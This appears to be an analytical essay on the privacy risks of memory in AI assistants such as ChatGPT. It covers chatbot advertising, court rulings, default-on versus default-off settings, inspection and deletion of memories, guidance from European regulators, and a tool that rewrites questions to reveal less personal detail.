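A user who is happy with how an assistant remembers her today still has to trust what the company will do with the data later. Bogen argues that companies that need money for computing power will look for new sources of revenue, and that a detailed record of someone's life is an obvious one. She adds that even without advertising, memory helps a company keep its customers, since a rival's assistant would know nothing about them.

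*From chatbots to adbots*, published in November 2024 by the UK-based charity Privacy International, predicted that targeted advertising would spread to chatbots next. OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT's conversations. Privacy International was sceptical, because Facebook and Instagram had also gone years without advertising before introducing it. By August 2026, OpenAI's European privacy policy did cover the use of past chats to personalise advertisements, with the user's consent. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reported the same month that Meta, Google and OpenAI were exploring chatbot advertising. Bogen told Axios that the more a system knows about someone, the easier it becomes to ask for further private details "in a way that feels natural".

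Regulators have begun to respond. On 1 October, the data-protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026).

Two weeks earlier, a court in Cologne had ruled on a related case, in which Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Snap over My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat. New users had to tap "Okay" on a notice saying that My AI could use their information to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements (Pfitzer, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, 2026). The court decided that Snap could not use personal information from the chats for advertising without explicit consent (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen*, 2026).

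The reasoning could also matter for memory. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, reports that the court required explicit consent for sensitive data even when a user volunteers it. If other courts agree, typing a sentence about antidepressants would not count as consent to store a note about them. OpenAI's advertising would then be easier to defend legally than its ordinary personalisation, which mostly doesn't rely on consent. But this is one regional court's decision about advertising, and other courts don't have to follow it.

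Supporters of personalisation see less reason for alarm. In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a report for the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Castro (2026) argues that policymakers should make personalisation more transparent and give users more control over it, rather than hold back its development. These measures would answer much of the complaint about advertising, provided the controls work.

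Training on personal data is harder to undo than using it for advertising. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data-protection authority, which accepted that it may be impossible to correct or erase personal data a model has learned without retraining or deleting the model. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a brief for Stanford University, warn that without clear rules the public depends largely on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily. Their warning applies more to the United States than to the EU, where the rules exist but regulators have been slow to apply them to AI.

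Data can also get out without the company intending it. A bug like the one that exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles in March 2023 would do more damage if it revealed a summary of someone's health, work and relationships. Bogen points out that many AI companies are young and have little experience looking after so much personal data.

Courts can interfere with deletion too. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order, and its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. The order concerned conversation logs, so memory didn't cause the problem, but people who confide more in an assistant because it remembers them leave more in those logs.

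European law gives only partial protection against such orders. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data has force in the EU only if an international agreement supports it, but a company may have another lawful ground for handing the data over.

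## The case for memory that is off by default and open to inspection

Critics of assistant memory often want both for it to stay off until the user turns it on and for users to be able to see, correct and delete what it contains. A company can offer either without the other. When OpenAI brought chat-history memory to paying Europeans in May 2025, it was off by default, but people who turned it on could not see a full list of what it used. The saved-memories feature that Americans received in 2024 gave them a list they could read and edit, but ChatGPT added to it without asking.

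### The argument for starting with memory off

Most people never change a default setting, so the company that picks it effectively decides for them. Article 25(2) of the GDPR, on data protection by default, allows only necessary processing unless the user chooses otherwise. An assistant can usually answer a question about cold remedies without knowing what the user said about her job in March. Critics conclude that an assistant should not use earlier conversations until the user asks it to.

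There is good evidence that defaults matter. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that employees of a large US company were much more likely to save for retirement when the company enrolled them automatically, even though they could opt out. Many also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, which few employees had chosen before automatic enrollment.

Memory probably works in a similar way. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. Only 25 had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to change its memory, but it had saved memories for 65. If it had saved details only on request, most participants would have had no saved memories, though some might have asked more often if ChatGPT hadn't been saving details anyway.

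The same inertia supports the main objection to default-off memory, which is that it denies help to people who never find the setting. With memory off, the traveller who learned from ChatGPT that she needed a fifth vaccination might have missed it. But ChatGPT users lose fairly little by turning memory on late, because old chats stay in the account and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create memories from them once memory is back on. Someone who turns it on after six months could therefore get much of the benefit quickly, but turning it off can't take back a detail that has already reached the user's employer. This difference is probably the best reason to start with memory off when a company doesn't know what a user wants.

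OpenAI could reply that continuity between conversations is the service it offers, since it presents memory as the basis for "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that OpenAI's scores rose between 2025 and 2026, from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts and from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences. These figures compare one memory system with another, so they don't measure how much an ordinary user would lose without memory. OpenAI also offers unpersonalised temporary chats, so ChatGPT can evidently answer questions without it.

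The reply is more convincing for agents. An agent that organises a house move over two months is useless if it forgets the moving date every evening. But a user who gives it that job has asked it to remember things from one day to the next, and it needs to remember the move, not her questions about antidepressants.

The legal part of the argument is less certain. If a company states its purpose as "personalisation", memory is plainly necessary for that purpose. Critics can answer that Article 25(2) would then prohibit almost nothing, because a company could define any optional feature as a separate purpose. That seems right, but the article doesn't specify how narrowly a company must define its purposes.

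The case is stronger for sensitive details. If a company relies on explicit consent to store them, it can't get that consent from a setting it switched on itself. The company also can't predict which conversations will turn to an illness. Despite OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT had saved sensitive details about most participants in the study by Dash and colleagues. A company that can't reliably filter out these details has good reason to ask users before it saves anything.

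People may agree to a memory prompt without thinking about it. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that removing the opt-out button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A memory prompt with a bright "Turn on" button and a faint "Not now" could have a similar effect. This is a reason to design better prompts, not to treat silence as agreement. For example, an assistant could wait until a user mentions her gluten allergy for the third time and then offer to remember that one fact, so that she at least knows what she is agreeing to.

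### Where companies have set the default

OpenAI sets different defaults for different customers. Popular Science's *How to turn off ChatGPT memory* describes ChatGPT's memories as on by default. OpenAI's current help page explains how to turn memory off but doesn't state the default for personal accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* and *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian version of its release notes for smaller companies, are more specific about the defaults for business customers.

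| ChatGPT feature | Users | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-history memory (2025) | Paying users in Europe | Off |
| Chat-history memory (2025) | Free users in Europe | A prompt asks them |
| Chat-history memory (2025) | Personal accounts elsewhere | On, if memory was already on |
| Improved memory (2026) | Eligible Enterprise workspaces | On after about two weeks of early access, unless an administrator opts out |
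| Improved memory (2026) | Healthcare and regulated workspaces | Off until an administrator makes it available |
| Computer History (2026) | Business users in Europe | Off until an administrator enables it and the employee opts in |

The Decoder reported that, outside Europe, free users got the upgrade automatically only if they already had memory turned on. Because memory was on by default, that would have included most people who had never touched the setting.

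The healthcare default shows that OpenAI can ship the same feature switched off. Its reason seems to be contractual. OpenAI warns these customers that their agreement on patient data under US health privacy law does not cover improved memory, and tells them not to enter such data when using the feature. The default on personal accounts includes no such warning for a patient who describes the same illness.

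Google has also set different defaults for different kinds of memory. It turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default when it introduced the feature in August 2025, but with Personal Intelligence it left the connections to Gmail and other services off until the user enabled them.

Microsoft's Recall is the best-known case of a company reversing a default. This Windows feature, announced in May 2024, takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen on their computer. Security researchers soon showed that malicious software could read the stored data, and the UK's data-protection authority asked Microsoft about its safeguards. On 7 June, before the planned release, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. It also added encryption and required users to confirm their identity before opening the archive, then postponed the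 release for further testing.

No regulator had ordered the change, so Recall isn't a legal precedent. It also differs from assistant memory because it stores screenshots on the user's computer and can capture passwords or messages from other people. But it shows that a large company can change a default within weeks when criticism is strong enough. OpenAI later released a similar feature, Computer History, that was off by default.

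### What a user would need to see

Someone who has chosen to turn memory on can still be surprised by what it contains. If an assistant has stored the note "user takes medication for depression", the user needs to see the note and know which chat it came from, since the assistant may have misread a question she asked on behalf of her sister. She also needs to see anything the assistant has concluded from the note, such as that she finds mornings difficult, and a record of when the assistant used the note. If the note went into a letter to her employer, deleting it afterwards won't help much, but the record at least lets her know to talk to her employer.

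Joshi and Bogen want developers to build much of this into the way they store memories. Each memory would include its source, its date and the context in which the assistant created it, and developers could trace how it influenced an agent's behaviour. Users could restrict whole categories, such as health. For now, Joshi and Bogen prefer storing personal details in a database to training them into a model's weights, because a database is easier to divide up, explain and correct. They also argue that users can't protect their privacy alone, so companies should set protective defaults, limit what they use memories for, process more data on the user's own device and help independent researchers test for harm.

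ChatGPT offers parts of this, but its "Sources" panel appears under the answer it relates to, so a user who wanted to know everywhere her medication had come up would have to go back through old answers.

A complete list of saved memories would not solve the problem, because chat-history memory can also draw on chats that never produced a note. Dash and colleagues give some idea of how much those chats could add. In the conversations they studied, only about 9% of users' messages had led ChatGPT to save something. The researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to the remaining messages as well. They then used embeddings to score how similar each predicted note was to the closest real one, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average score from 1, so a higher number means more new information.

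The predicted notes scored about 0.46 against ChatGPT's real ones. In the other direction the score was about 0.1, so the predicted notes covered most of what ChatGPT had saved and much more. The share containing psychological information also rose slightly, from 52% to between 55% and 59%. Someone who has read every saved memory could therefore still know little about what her chat history reveals, although these results don't show that ChatGPT uses all the extra material.

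Inspection also helps people who aren't worried about privacy. In tests that Neowin reported, OpenAI's newest system scored 75.1% for staying accurate over time, up from 52.2%, which still leaves many outdated memories for users to correct. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had relied on the old list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change to a summary disruptive. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

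### Deleting one note

Suppose the user finds the medication note in her list and deletes it. ChatGPT stops using the note, but the March chat where she mentioned the drug is still in her history. If chat-history memory is on, ChatGPT can find the fact there and warn her in May that a cough syrup might interact with her antidepressant. To her it looks as if the deletion failed, even though the note is gone.

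In the newer system she can select "Delete and turn off memory", which clears the remembered information shown in her summary. But if she turns memory back on in the autumn, ChatGPT may learn about the drug again from the March chat. She can prevent this by deleting the chat, but then she loses the advice about side effects that she wanted to keep.

Other notes may also survive. Dash and colleagues measured the overlap between a memory's words and the user's history, which fell from 84% to 70% when they left memories from past conversations out of the comparison. They suggest that old memories may influence new ones. Some of the drop must be coincidence, since a longer text contains more matching words, but the result is a good reason to look for related notes before assuming that a fact is gone.

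A better delete button would show her the source chat and any related notes, and let her choose what to remove. It could also let her keep the chat but stop memory from using the passage about the drug. That would work until she mentioned the drug somewhere else. To block the fact everywhere, the system would have to keep some record of it.

### What regulators recommend

The most detailed official advice on these problems is in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD. It describes two extremes, one where an organisation puts everything into one store and lets the agent decide what to use, and one where it separates memory by purpose, case and user. A travel agency that chose separation could store a customer's wheelchair request with the booking, where an agent writing marketing emails couldn't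 find it. The AEPD lets organisations decide how much to separate memory, but wants them to keep at least different purposes apart.

The AEPD also recommends strict retention periods for each category of data and regular cleaning, such as removing outdated entries, checking for contradictions and deleting passwords that the agent no longer needs. OpenAI's background updates can correct a memory of a past trip but still keep it, whereas under a retention period it would eventually be deleted.

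The guide is more cautious about defaults. It suggests letting organisations or users disable persistent memory for some kinds of processing, particularly high-risk tasks. The AEPD adds that disabling memory is different from telling an agent to ignore what it has stored. By that standard, OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" is not a substitute for deletion.

The guide also warns that a detailed log, which lets people check what an agent did with their data, can itself become a means of surveillance. A record of every time an assistant used the medication note would mention her depression again and again. The AEPD suggests that organisations log only what they need for traceability and security, replace names with codes and set expiry dates.

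The guide is not legally binding, although the GDPR duties it discusses are. The AEPD calls it an introduction and says it does not cover domestic use of AI agents. Its advice therefore suits a company that gives agents to its staff better than a person chatting with ChatGPT at home. The Irish authority, rather than the AEPD, would also take the lead in most disputes about ChatGPT.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office raised similar concerns in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026), warning that organisations might define their purposes too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks, and that personal assistants could concentrate a lot of information about someone in one place. The first warning supports the critics' reading of data protection by default, but the report is early thinking, not formal guidance.

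The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has addressed the issue through an international treaty, Convention 108. In May 2026 the treaty's committee published a draft of its *Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection in the context of LLM-based systems* (2026). The committee warns that people may be unable to exercise their rights if they have no accessible traces of what a system did with their data and no effective interface. It also argues that doing a risk assessment does not make a product acceptable, and that sometimes the right conclusion is to redesign the system or not to start processing at all. *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the draft as "a structured warning" that many familiar design choices fit poorly with long-standing principles.

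PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* reports that the Council of Europe draft was due before the committee's Bureau in September 2026, after which the November plenary could adopt it. Adoption would give the text more authority but would not create new obligations. The draft states that the guidelines supplement the treaty and do not modify it.

### Rewriting questions before ChatGPT sees them

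Users can also try to protect themselves without waiting for companies or regulators. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message, alerts the user to sensitive details and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. They used one model fine-tuned on data from five users and another given ten examples in its prompt. GPT-4o compared each original message with its rewrite and judged which attributed less to the user. It chose the rewrite in 94.4% of cases for the fine-tuned model and in every case for the prompted one. Two of the researchers also compared ChatGPT's answers and found that those to the rewritten messages were still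 useful 87% of the time for the fine-tuned model and 91% for the prompted one.

These results are promising but less impressive than they sound. With so few messages, 94.4% means about two failures. The comparison is also weak, because a reworded message can reveal less than the original and still reveal too much. The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT would save a memory from the new wording, and their data suggest that it sometimes would. One participant asked what Schopenhauer meant by a particular sentence, without mentioning anything personal, and ChatGPT recorded that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject. A neutral question about quitting cannabis could lead to a similar note.

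The tool can also remove details the user needs to include. Someone who asks which cold remedy to buy may get dangerous advice if the rewritten question leaves out her antidepressant. She needs ChatGPT to use that detail for one answer and not carry it into later chats. A temporary chat can do that more reliably than rewording the question.
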